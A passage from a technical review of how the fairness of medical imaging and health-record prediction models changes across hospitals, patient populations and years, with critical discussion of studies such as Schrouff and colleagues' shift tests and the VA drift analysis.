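2. It turns the patient's recorded group, such as race, into a list of numbers called a query.
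3. It compares the query with each part of the image and computes a weight for that part.
4. It adds the weighted features back to the original ones and makes its prediction from the result.

This is nearly the reverse of fair representation learning, because the network uses the patient's group instead of hiding it. Tian and colleagues report that it improved fairness-adjusted performance in both situations. However, a clinic has to supply the protected attribute for every patient, and the test covers one change of equipment at one institution. If the 2,000 glaucoma test patients match the dataset's overall proportions, only about 174 of them are Asian.

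Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RED-Sphere*, instead kept the type of image the same and changed the patients. They trained models on SLO images of White patients only, to detect diabetic eye disease and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. They then tested the models on Asian and Black patients from the same dataset, whose data they had also not used to choose any settings. An adversary would not help here, because the training data contain only one group.

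Their method instead weakens the network's response to sharp edges and strong textures, which may vary with pigmentation and camera, but keeps part of the signal because lesions have edges too. It raised the F1 score, averaged over the disease classes, in all 20 comparisons (two diseases and ten network designs). The average gain was 1.28 points for macular degeneration and 2.98 for diabetic eye disease. These are gains in accuracy for the two new groups, but they do not measure the gap between those groups and White patients, and the test did not involve a second hospital.

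### Foundation models at outside hospitals

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images. A vision-language foundation model learns from images paired with text. CheXzero, for example, used the X-rays and written reports in MIMIC-CXR, without disease labels, to learn to give an X-ray and its own report similar features. To check an X-ray for pneumonia, a user types one sentence saying the patient has it and another saying the patient does not. The program picks the sentence whose features are closer to those of the image.

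CheXzero, a vision-language model trained without labelled images, might escape some of the bias in labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network trained on labels. The two were about equally accurate on the MIMIC-CXR test images, with an AUROC for "No Finding" of 0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the ordinary network, but CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps for every attribute and task. On CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr, the ordinary network generally had the smaller gaps. Neither model had any fairness training, but the home test on MIMIC-CXR again favoured the model that was generally less fair elsewhere.

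The researchers also tested CheXzero on findings it had not been trained to detect. Of the 174 radiographic findings labeled in PadChest, they kept the 48 that had more than 100 images and on which the model had an AUROC of at least 0.7. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48. It differed between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 by more than 20 points for 45 of them.

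The most extreme figures are based on few images. The gap between the two age groups was 100 points for a tracheostomy tube (a breathing tube through the neck), but only 163 images had that label. About 9% of PadChest images come from patients aged 18 to 40, which suggests that about 14 of the 163 were from the younger group. The consistency across findings is more convincing than any single gap.

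The comparison with radiologists calls for similar caution. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero matched three radiologists in accuracy but had larger gaps between groups. If those images had the same racial mix as the whole archive, about 36 would come from Black patients, and only the ones that show a given disease would count towards the false-negative rate for that disease.

Adding the patient's group to the typed sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for some conditions, such as lung opacity, but not for pneumonia. Like fair identity attention, this method explicitly uses the patient's group.

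Researchers can also apply fair representation learning to a foundation model without changing the network, by removing demographic information from its features before training a small disease classifier on them. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE, the linear erasure method, to erase sex, race and age together from CheXpert features. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which the classifier classified sick patients as healthy.

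| Foundation model | Features | AUROC of a neural-network probe for age | Excess underdiagnosis of patients under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Original | 0.82 | 16.7 points |
| BiomedCLIP | After LEACE | 0.56 | 5.4 points |
| RAD-DINO | Original | 0.85 | 13.6 points |
| RAD-DINO | After LEACE | 0.69 | 10.1 points |

The excess, measured relative to the largest age group, fell further in the model that lost more of its age information, though two models are too few to establish a rule. Erasure lowered the AUROC for disease by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, it also moved the underdiagnosis rate of patients aged 80 or over from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but this could be due to chance.

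These results are not direct evidence of how the method would perform at a new hospital. Askari and Golnari trained and tested on patients from the same archive, and they fitted the erasure on all the sampled records, including those of the test patients. They also trained separate classifiers on the NIH archive, where the pattern of gaps was so different that they chose not to pool the two. They did not test a cleaned classifier from one archive on the other, which would take little extra work and be informative.

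Newer vision-language methods with fairness built into training have produced smaller gaps between groups on more than one dataset, but few of the tests isolate a change of hospital. *FairEnc* (2026) describes a glaucoma model whose fair pretraining raised both fairness and accuracy on its main Harvard dataset. The model was also tested on a second dataset of colour photographs of the eye, a different kind of image from the one used to develop it. There it had the smallest gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds of all the methods compared, for both sex and age, even though its fair pretraining had not covered age. However, other methods were more accurate on that dataset.

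*CIV-DG* (2026) tests its new method on tumour slides for performance at unseen sites and on chest X-rays for fairness, so it does not show that the method is fair at an unseen hospital. On the slides, from the Camelyon17 dataset, the method had the best worst-group accuracy, at 70.5% against 69.9% for the next best. On the X-rays, a benchmark drawn from several sources, its gap in error rates was 6.8 points, compared with 14.8 for CLIP, a general-purpose vision-language model, and 11.6 for its medical counterpart, MedCLIP.

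A model can also have small gaps between groups because it performs poorly for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) studied models that write radiology reports. On MIMIC-CXR, several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps but wrote substantially worse reports than the leading models. On PadChest, the Spanish archive, the fairness-trained model roughly matched the best existing model in overall quality and had much smaller gaps by age and sex.

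### Race is the hardest attribute to test across sites

Among the six archives that Yang and colleagues used in 2024, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so their only outside test of racial fairness was from MIMIC-CXR in Boston to CheXpert at Stanford. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025), which presents a vision-language method, tests chest X-ray transfer in the other direction, from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. *CIPHER* (2026), which adds synthetic images to the training data, does the same. Both archives come from American academic hospitals, and in both, software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. A method can do well on this pair and still fail at a rural clinic or in another country.

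What a network learns to detect as race in one country may not correspond to race in another. *Lost in Translation* (2026) trained classifiers to predict sex, age and race from American chest X-rays, then applied them to archives from other countries. The sex and age classifiers carried over well, but the race classifier's predictions deviated substantially from the racial make-up expected from national censuses. A census is a rough standard because hospital patients are not a random sample of a country, and the comparison cannot identify which individual predictions were wrong. Still, an adversary trained in Boston learns to detect race from whatever distinguishes Black, White and Asian patients in Boston's images. If those differences come partly from local circumstances, such as who gets a portable X-ray, removing them protects patients only where the same circumstances hold.

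## Tracing why fairness was lost between clinics and care units

Yuzhe Yang and colleagues measured how much a chest X-ray model's fairness gap grew between Stanford and Boston, but their formula could not show whether the patients, the images or the labels were responsible. A hospital needs to know the cause, because a remedy for a change in the patient mix may do nothing about a change of camera. Schrouff and colleagues developed tests for which parts of the data changed and applied them to two models that became less fair in a new setting, one for skin conditions and one for intensive care. Neither model had been trained for fairness.

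### Testing each variable for a change

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers draw a causal graph of the task. For skin conditions, arrows run from age and sex to the condition, and from all three to the photographs.
2. They add the site to the graph and ask whether it affects each variable directly or only through that variable's causes.
3. They reweight the patients so that the variable's causes have the same distribution at both sites.
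4. They compare the weighted averages of the variable at the two sites. If the averages still differ by more than chance allows, they draw an arrow from the site to that variable.

Suppose that 20% of patients at one clinic and 50% at another are over 65. At both clinics, a certain skin condition affects 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, so its overall frequency is 3.6% at the first clinic and 6% at the second. Each patient is then given a weight of one divided by the share of their age group at their own clinic. At the first clinic, older patients get a weight of 5 and younger ones 1.25, while everyone at the second gets a weight of 2. Both age groups now have equal total weight at each clinic, and the weighted frequency is 6% at both, so the original difference came entirely from the clinics' different age mixes. If the condition instead affected 20% of older patients at the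 second clinic, its weighted frequency there would be 11%, and the test would indicate a change in how common the condition is at a given age.

With many causes, nobody can count the shares directly, so Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict the site from the causes and calculate the weights from its output. They cap the weights at 10 so that a few unusual patients don't dominate the average. A photograph contains too many numbers to test one by one, so they run the photographs through a model trained to recognise the condition and test its outputs. The tests miss any change that doesn't affect those outputs, and any change that leaves a variable's average the same.

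They checked the method on samples they constructed. When they compared random samples of the same skin data, the tests falsely detected a shift 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some of the younger acne patients from one sample, the tests correctly detected a shift in age and in the frequency of acne but not in the photographs.

### A skin model in Colombia and Australia

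The skin model takes one to six photographs plus the patient's age and sex, and chooses among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a teledermatology service in two US states. They tested it on 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives top-3 accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the correct condition was among the model's three highest-ranked answers.

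| Age group | United States (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30 to 44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45 to 64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65 to 89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Largest gap | 1.05 | 12.86 | 21.3 |

The model looked fair by age in the United States and was clearly unfair in Colombia. The US test set had only 194 patients in the oldest group, so the standard error of their accuracy is about 2.3 points and a real gap of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The Colombian gap is more than three standard errors wide. Including the 544 children in the Colombian data would widen it to about 16 points. The model reached 85.3% accuracy on these children, although it was trained only on adults.

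The tests showed that the patient mix, the labels and the images all differed between the American and Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44 against 40). Three of the 27 conditions still differed in frequency after reweighting for age and sex. The photographs differed even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For example, women over 65 with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, typically had three photographs each in the United States and five in Colombia. That comparison rests on 61 American and 18 Colombian cases.

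These findings narrow the search for a cause but do not show how much each of the three changes contributed to the 12.86 points. A detected shift does not always open a gap, since the same move left the gap between women and men at about one point and the gap between skin types at about six. One result counts against the simplest explanation, that Colombia had more of the conditions on which the model is less accurate. Within seborrhoeic keratosis alone, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, so the relation between age and accuracy changed even for a single condition.

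The number of detected changes also depends on the amount of data. In the Australian clinics, 25 of the 27 conditions differed in frequency, compared with three in Colombia. The Australian patients do differ more, since many were seen for suspected cancer. But there were also nearly twelve times as many of them, and a larger sample makes smaller differences detectable.

One remedy is to train on more varied patients. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian cases to the American ones, retrained the model and tested it in Colombia. Overall accuracy held up better, but the gap between age groups was still 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 to 12.9 before, depending on whether the model gets one answer or three. The added cases made the training set more like the Colombian data in some respects and less like it in others, such as the frequency of cancers.

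### From general to cardiac intensive care

The second model uses data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will stay longer than three days. Its 59,351 features include vital signs, laboratory results and medication. All the records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units (17,641 in the dataset) and then applied it to patients from the two cardiac units (10,442). Many American hospitals have only one intensive care unit for everyone, so a model trained on general patients may well be used on cardiac patients.

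Average accuracy rose slightly after the move, from 78.6% to 79.7%. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about seven points, but the ranking of the groups changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the less well served in the general units, at 78.8%, and among the best served in the cardiac units, at 83.2%. The gap between women and men grew from about one point to 2.7.

Here too the tests found a compound shift. Cardiac patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. After adjustment for age and sex, five of 30 recorded illnesses differed in frequency, and treatments differed even among patients with the same illnesses. The tests found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results or length of stay. These differences probably all come from the reason for admission, which was not in the data.

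Schrouff and colleagues then tried to make the model fair before moving it. They adjusted its predictions separately for each age group until the groups met equalized odds in the general units. This changed the model's outputs but not its features, so the experiment does not test fair representation learning.

In the general units, the correction nearly eliminated the equalized-odds gap, reducing it to about 0.00001, and cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from 7% to 11.4%. A correction for demographic parity worked just as well in the general units but did not help in the cardiac units, where the gap rose from 0.066 to 0.078, less than the variation between training runs.

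The groups of patients the model served well changed, which suggests why the correction backfired. Suppose the model misses 40% of long stays among middle-aged patients in the general units and 30% among older ones. The correction makes the model flag more middle-aged patients until it misses 30% in both groups. If the model already missed 30% in both groups in the cardiac units, the same adjustment lowers the miss rate for middle-aged patients there to 20% and creates a 10-point gap.

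### Why hiding the group or dropping variables would not have helped

A fair representation might do better, because it changes how the model represents patients as well as how it scores them. Schrouff and colleagues did not train one, but they analysed the main methods theoretically and concluded that each is designed for one kind of shift.

If the sites differ only in how many patients belong to each group, a model trained to treat the groups equally at the source will also do so at the target. If only the images differ, the developer has to hide both the patient's group and the site. In 2019, Candice Schumann and colleagues proposed doing this with two adversaries, one trained to predict the group and the other the site. The method requires data from the target site. According to Schrouff and colleagues, it works when the images are the only thing that differs.

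The method becomes hard to apply when the groups are also unevenly spread over the sites, because the adversaries would then have to cover every combination of group and site. Four age groups, two sexes and five hospitals make 40 combinations. A training batch of 256 patients has about six in each, too few to compare distributions, and class-conditional training would halve that number. Removing information about the site also weakens the signal for a disease that is more common at one site, just as marginal removal does when prevalence differs between groups.

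Another approach is to keep only inputs that meet the formal conditions for fairness to carry over, as in the method Singh, Singh and colleagues tested on acute kidney injury. Schrouff and colleagues list the inputs that would remain. They separate diagnosis, where the disease causes the inputs, from risk prediction, where the inputs are risk factors that cause the outcome. They assume the aim is equalized odds for diagnosis and demographic parity for risk prediction.

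| What differs between the sites | Inputs left for diagnosis | Inputs left for risk prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patient mix | The images or measurements | Measurements and demographics |
| Only the images or measurements | Only age, sex and other demographics | None |
| Only the labels | None | None |
| Several of these | None | None |

A model with no inputs is perfectly fair but useless. A model with only demographics is little more useful, since it would diagnose skin disease without any information about the skin. The method would leave no inputs under the compound shift in the intensive care data.

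The remaining methods adapt the model to the new site using labelled patients from there. They produce a separate model for each hospital and usually carry no guarantee. Schrouff and colleagues therefore also recommend measures outside the algorithm, such as collecting data early from the places where the model will be used and monitoring the model afterwards.

Their argument depends on simplified graphs and on requiring a guarantee. A method without a guarantee can still reduce a gap in practice, as adversarial training did on average for chest X-rays.

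### Records from many American hospitals

Two units of one hospital show only a few of the ways care can differ. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used the eICU database of American intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015, with 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals after exclusions. They trained an ordinary logistic regression at each of the ten largest hospitals to predict death in hospital and tested each model at the other nine. The models used 14 features, which included age, blood pressure and laboratory values but not race. The fairness measure was the difference in false-negative rate between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, and all other patients. A false negative here is a patient who died but whom the model had placed below the risk threshold.

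Across the pairs of hospitals, the median AUROC was 0.80, with half of the values between 0.78 and 0.83. The median gap in false-negative rate was 9.3 percentage points, with half between 4.6 and 16.8. Some models missed more deaths in the minority group and others in the majority group. The gap did not vary across hospitals in the same way as AUROC or calibration, so a hospital could not infer it from these usual checks.

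The researchers then pooled the hospitals into four regions and trained on 5,000 stays from each instead of 1,631. Accuracy varied much less between regions, with half of the AUROC values between 0.795 and 0.813, and the median fairness gap fell to 4.0 points. They conclude that pooling does not remove unfairness.

However, chance could produce gaps of this size. Suppose a fifth of patients belong to the minority group, 6.5% of all patients die, and the model misses 30% of deaths in both groups. A sample of 1,631 stays would then include about 21 deaths in the minority group, and the median measured gap between the groups would be about 7.5 points. With 5,000 stays it would be about 4 points. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients, of whom perhaps five died. The study is good evidence that a fairness gap measured at one hospital is a poor guide to the gap at another, but it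 can't separate real changes in fairness from unreliable measurement.

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara also looked for the causes of the shifts. Schrouff and colleagues drew their graph by hand, but this study used an algorithm that infers the arrows from dependence patterns in the data. In the resulting graph, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measurements. Race directly affected nine clinical features, four of which also varied by hospital. An adversary trained at one hospital may therefore miss some traces of race at another, as with race in chest X-rays. The overall size of the shift between two hospitals was only weakly related to how much accuracy and calibration deteriorated.

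The effects of pooling can also be hard to predict. Using the same database, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained ordinary models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added up to 1,000 from another, and repeated this for 12 hospitals. At one of the 12, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". They tested three plausible rules for choosing which data to add, based on the group's share of the new data, the number of its patients in that data, and the data's similarity to the home hospital's, but none predicted which groups would gain.

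Tan and colleagues tested each model on 400 patients, so a group that makes up a tenth of them has 40, and one patient changes its accuracy by 2.5 points. A modest benefit from one of the rules could go undetected in a sample this small. They found that accuracy for a group was lower when the share of its patients the model flagged was further from the share who had the outcome. Part of this relation is automatic, because the gap between those two shares cannot exceed the group's error rate. Adding data and recalibrating the scores worked better than adding data alone.

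### An opioid model among veterans

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger second site. It tested an ordinary logistic regression, trained on surgical patients at Stanford, on 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration. The model predicts whether a patient will receive a new opioid prescription 90 to 180 days after an operation. This outcome occurred in 14.7% of the Stanford patients and 34.3% of the veterans.

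The AUROC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among the veterans. It was about equal across groups at Stanford, but gaps appeared among the veterans: 0.68 for Hispanic patients against 0.70 for others, and 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before surgery against 0.68 for those who had not. Some of these gaps may have existed at Stanford without being visible. The Stanford test set had 8,301 patients, and the AUROC for a group of 1,200 of them would have a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gap by ethnicity.

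The gap by earlier opioid use also needs careful interpretation. Both groups scored below the overall AUROC of 0.70 because earlier use strongly predicts later use, but can't help a model rank patients who all have the same earlier-use status. A low AUROC within such a group shows that the remaining information predicts later use only weakly, which doesn't by itself mean the model treats the group badly.

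Naderalvojoud and colleagues then retrained the model on the veterans. The AUROC rose to 0.82, but the gaps by earlier opioid use and by severity of other illnesses remained. They also used decision curves, which show the benefit of acting on a model at each level of risk where a doctor might act. The benefit is the value of the cases found minus the harm of false alarms. Among patients with earlier opioid use, the risk level above which treating everyone is no longer worthwhile rose from about 20% at Stanford to about 50% among the veterans. That level equals the frequency of the outcome in the group, so it rose because more of these veterans went on using opioids. A threshold chosen at Stanford would flag far too many of them to be useful.

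A second ordinary method, which combines many decision trees, gave larger gaps by sex and obesity and smaller ones by depression and ethnicity, but the gap by earlier opioid use remained. The study suggests fair representation learning as a possible remedy but did not test it, and warns that it could hide differences between groups that doctors need to know about.

### Fairness-trained record models at a second hospital

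Researchers have developed many fair representations for health records. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) compares its own model with three others: one trained against an adversary, one that learns to rebuild damaged records while giving extra weight to some patients, and one that pulls each patient's features towards those of an artificial copy with a different race or sex. Researchers appear to have rarely tested such models at a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

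The closest study is *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, by Jenny Yang, Andrew Soltan and colleagues (2023). They trained a network at Oxford's hospitals to detect COVID-19 from emergency patients' blood tests and vital signs, along with an adversary trained to predict each patient's ethnicity. The adversary received the predicted risk and the true diagnosis but not the features, so the training aimed for equalized odds in the output, and the network's inner layers could still encode ethnicity. The method is therefore related to class-conditional removal, but it does not produce a fair representation in the strict sense.

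They tested the model on later Oxford patients and at three other English hospital groups. The table gives the standard deviation of the true-positive and false-positive rates across ethnic groups, in percentage points.

| Test site | COVID-19 cases | True-positive spread, ordinary | True-positive spread, adversarial | False-positive spread, ordinary | False-positive spread, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
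| Oxford | 2,012 | 3.87 | 2.24 | 5.74 | 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 9.85 | 9.75 | 5.10 | 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.64 | 9.54 | 10.39 | 9.70 |

Adversarial training cut the spread in true-positive rate by 42% at Oxford and by 0.1 points at each of the other sites. The largest improvement in false-positive rate was in Birmingham. AUROC changed by no more than 0.01 at any site. Jenny Yang and colleagues present the results as an improvement in fairness across sites. The changes were in that direction, but the gain in detecting sick patients equally well was very small outside Oxford. The figures from the other sites are also uncertain because some groups were small. Bedfordshire had only 36 Black patients, of whom perhaps four had COVID-19.

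In a second experiment, the adversary tried to predict the hospital instead. The true-positive spread improved slightly, from 2.00 to 1.73 points. But the method needed training patients from all four hospital groups, and the test patients came from the same four, so the improvement is not evidence of how fair the model would be at a new hospital.

Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, did test features on a second database, but only to measure how much they revealed about patients' sex, age and race. They trained ordinary models to predict death or organ failure from intensive care records in the MIMIC-IV database, then trained probes on the frozen features. For one model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 for sex, 0.87 for age and 0.81 for race. On eICU patients, without retraining the model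 or the probes, they reached 0.73, 0.79 and 0.77.

This is mildly encouraging for fair representation learning. Much of what identifies a patient's group in one database also does so in another, so an adversary trained on the first would hide some of the information that identifies groups in the second. But the drop for sex is large, and a probe trained on eICU patients might find more group information than the transferred probe did.

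Liao and Voldman also built a model that splits its features into a part meant to hold the sensitive attribute and a part meant to exclude it, and uses only the second part for prediction. Its typical error on a 24-point scale of organ failure rose from 1.69 to between 1.73 and 1.91. They did not test whether the separation holds on eICU. They judged the separation by how well the first part predicts the attribute, which does not show how much the second part still reveals about it.

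### A readmission model whose "domains" are racial groups

*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) combines synthetic patients with invariant representations to predict whether people with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. Lu and Xu pooled records from 130 American hospitals, trained on patients of one race and tested on patients of the other three. The "unseen target domains" in their results are therefore racial groups, not hospitals, and patients from the same hospital can appear in both training and test data. They leave tests on other hospitals' data to future work.

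The method has two parts. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, generates extra patients from the training group. The prediction network then receives a penalty for any difference between the features of real and synthetic patients. The penalty is the average squared distance between every real patient's features z and every synthetic patient's features z̃, which one can split into three parts:

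$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \tilde z \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - \tilde\mu \rVert^2 + \text{spread of } z + \text{spread of } \tilde z$$

where μ and μ̃ are the average features and each spread is the total variance. The penalty therefore brings the two averages together and also squeezes all patients towards a single point, which only the prediction error resists. Nothing in it refers to race, and it could not, because the training data contain one racial group. The features are invariant between real and invented patients of the same race, a different property from the one that fair representation learning seeks.

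The full method reduced the gap in positive predictions between racial groups from 0.20–0.23 to 0.07–0.08, depending on the training group, and the equalized-odds gap from 0.18–0.21 to 0.06–0.07. These reductions are large, but the accuracy results make them hard to interpret. Five competing methods did worse than guessing in nearly every comparison, with AUROCs below 0.5 and as low as 0.34. Reversing the ranking of a model that scores 0.34 would raise its score to 0.66, so those methods were probably adapted to the task incorrectly. A better comparison is with the paper's own network without its two additions, which the full method beat by about 0.02 AUROC on average.

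The accuracy figures are also odd. When trained on Asian patients, a group of about 500 people, the plain network was right for only 10% to 11% of the other patients. A model that flagged everyone would be about that accurate if 11% of patients return within 30 days. At that rate, a model that flagged nobody would be right 89% of the time, more often than the full method was in any of its 12 tests.

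*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* also uses held-out records from this pooled dataset for its main test. Readers can easily mistake such a test for one across hospitals because of the dataset's name.

### How far to trust a diagnosis of the shift

The tests of Schrouff and colleagues can show that something changed, but a negative result is weak evidence that nothing did. In the intensive care data, they found no direct effect of the unit on length of stay. That test had to balance thousands of treatment counts between the units, and the classifier used for the weights could tell the units apart with 87% accuracy. Few general patients resembled cardiac ones closely enough to compare, so the test had little power. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading the results as a list of possible problems, not as proof that the remaining variables are stable.

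Tracing the cause is harder for a hospital about to adopt a model, because it has less data. Schrouff and colleagues found that false alarms became more erratic as they reduced the number of patients used to fit the weights from 5,000 to 100. Testing whether the labels or the images have changed also requires diagnoses from the new site.

The result also depends on the causal graph, which determines which variables the researchers balance before each comparison. For skin disease, they assumed that the condition causes the photograph, but the recorded label is largely the opinion of clinicians, so the photograph arguably causes the label. With that arrow reversed, the researchers would balance only age and sex before testing the photographs, and a difference in how common a condition is could register as a change in the images. In addition, some Australian diagnoses came from biopsies, while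 the American ones came from panels of clinicians, and no test on the recorded labels can distinguish a change in disease from a change in how doctors confirm it.

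## Following fairness gaps over years of patient records

Even within one hospital, treatments, record-keeping and the mix of patients change over time, sometimes suddenly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model that raised 43% more alerts in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, leading hospitals to disable it temporarily. Researchers have documented this kind of drift in accuracy many times, but they know much less about drift in fairness, and the longest record of it comes from ordinary models.

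### Ten years of operations on American veterans

Davis and colleagues followed 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They used the 2013 operations to train three random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission or pneumonia within 30 days. The models had no fairness training, and a random forest has no learned features from which a developer could remove group information. The study therefore provides evidence about how fairness gaps change over time, but not about how well fair representations hold up.

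The researchers applied the unchanged models to every operation from 2014 to 2023. For each quarter, they measured the fairness gaps between Black and White patients and between women and men. The models did not use race as an input. Over the period, the share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and unplanned readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

Some gaps existed from the start. Each model used one risk threshold for everybody, and women had fewer complications than men. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 points higher for women than for men, but its true-positive rate was 18 points lower. Both gaps would be expected if the model flags women less often. Only about 2% of patients develop pneumonia, so the accuracy gap mostly reflects a lower rate of false alarms among women.

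The table shows how some of the gaps changed. Calibration means the average distance between predicted and actual risk.

| Model | Groups | Metric | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Black and White | Accuracy, calibration | Both groups drifted alike and the gap held | Gap unchanged |
| Pneumonia | Black and White | Accuracy, false alarms | Both groups got worse, Black patients faster, and the gap widened | Both groups improved but the gap stayed |
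| Pneumonia | Women and men | Calibration | Men got worse, women did not, and the gap narrowed | Men improved more than women and the gap was larger than without updates |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Accuracy, false alarms | Gap widened | No clear effect |
| Death | Women and men | Accuracy, false alarms | Gap widened | Widened less |
| Readmission | Women and men | Accuracy, false alarms | Gap widened | Back near its starting size |

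The readmission model got worse overall while its racial gaps stayed the same, so a hospital monitoring only those gaps would have missed the decline. The pneumonia model's performance fell more for Black patients. Their accuracy had started 1.3 points above that of White patients, so the gap probably closed and then opened in the other direction.

The pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed because its predictions for men, which were better calibrated in 2013, became less well calibrated. Over the same years, the accuracy gap between women and men grew. Whether an auditor concluded that the model had become more or less fair by sex would therefore depend on which metric the hospital tracked.

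Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested for straight-line trends, which can miss a gap that opens and closes again, as one might during the pandemic. An average quarter also had only about 3,700 operations on women, and fewer than 40 of those patients died, so the death model's true-positive rate for women could vary widely by chance.

### Updates aimed at the average patient

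The right-hand column of the table comes from a second version of each model, which the researchers updated automatically. The procedure monitored all patients together, as hospitals now usually do:

1. A program kept a running comparison of predicted risks with recent outcomes.
2. A drift detector raised an alert when the calibration error had clearly grown, and picked out the recent patients who reflected current conditions.
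3. A statistical test on those patients chose the mildest adequate correction to the risk scores. The options were to do nothing, to shift all the scores, to apply a straight-line correction or to fit a flexible curve.

Over the ten years, the procedure corrected the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, without changing the trees.

A single correction for all patients mostly fits the largest group, and 91% of these patients were men. Suppose a model gives some patients a 10% risk, but the true risk is now 7% for the men and still 10% for the women. Their average true risk is about 7.3%, so the update lowers all their scores to 7.3%. The men's scores are now nearly right, but the women's scores, which were right before the update, are 2.7 points too low.

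The changes among the veterans were milder. Updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women, which widened the gap between them again. Few people would prefer the narrower gap, since it came only from men's predictions getting worse without updates. The updates also had a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. Without updates, the readmission model caught a larger share of the patients who returned than it had in 2013, while the updated model caught a smaller share. This is probably because readmissions became rarer, so the old model overestimated risk and flagged more people. Recalibration lowered the scores, so fewer patients passed the threshold.

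The paper's discussion says that updating the pneumonia model eased some of the widening in its accuracy gap between women and men, but the statistical test found no significant difference between the updated and original models (P values of 0.73 to 0.75).

Retraining the whole model can also create a gap. Motta, Li and colleagues show this with 2,000 invented loan applicants in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*. At first, approval depended on income and not age, and a logistic regression gave age almost no weight. The researchers then changed the data so that older applicants tended to earn less and age itself counted against approval. A model retrained for accuracy put a large negative weight on age. Retraining it for equal approval rates instead reduced accuracy. A hospital that retrains on recent records faces the same choice between accuracy and equal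 rates whenever a protected attribute has become more predictive of the recorded outcome.

### Fair representations on later years of records

Fair representation learning might resist some of this drift. If only prevalence changes over the years, class-conditional invariance should in theory preserve equalized odds. A researcher could test this by training a fair representation on early records and measuring the gaps between groups in later ones. No published clinical study appears to have done this over several years.

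The English COVID-19 model described earlier comes closest to a test of fairness over time. Adversarial training made its true-positive rates more even across ethnic groups on later Oxford patients. But the test covered only one later period at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and the method did not produce a fair representation in the strict sense.

In a larger study, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used the same tools for a different purpose, trying to make features invariant across years. They divided intensive care records from the MIMIC-IV database in Boston into four periods between 2008 and 2019. They trained neural networks on the 2008–2016 records to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on the 2017–2019 records.

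Some predictions got worse over time. A sepsis network trained on data from 2008–2010 had an AUROC 0.09 lower on 2017–2019 data than a network trained on data from those later years. Among 100 typical patients in the later period, of whom 11 develop sepsis, the older network missed five cases and raised 32 false alarms. Its early results would have led doctors to expect four missed cases and 25 false alarms.

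Guo and colleagues then compared ordinary training with four methods that hide the period. The first used an adversary trained to predict which years a patient came from, and the second used an MMD penalty between periods. The third matched the averages and covariances of the features across periods, and the fourth was designed to learn features on which the same final classifier works best in every period. The team trained 20 networks for each setting. Some methods also received up to 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019.

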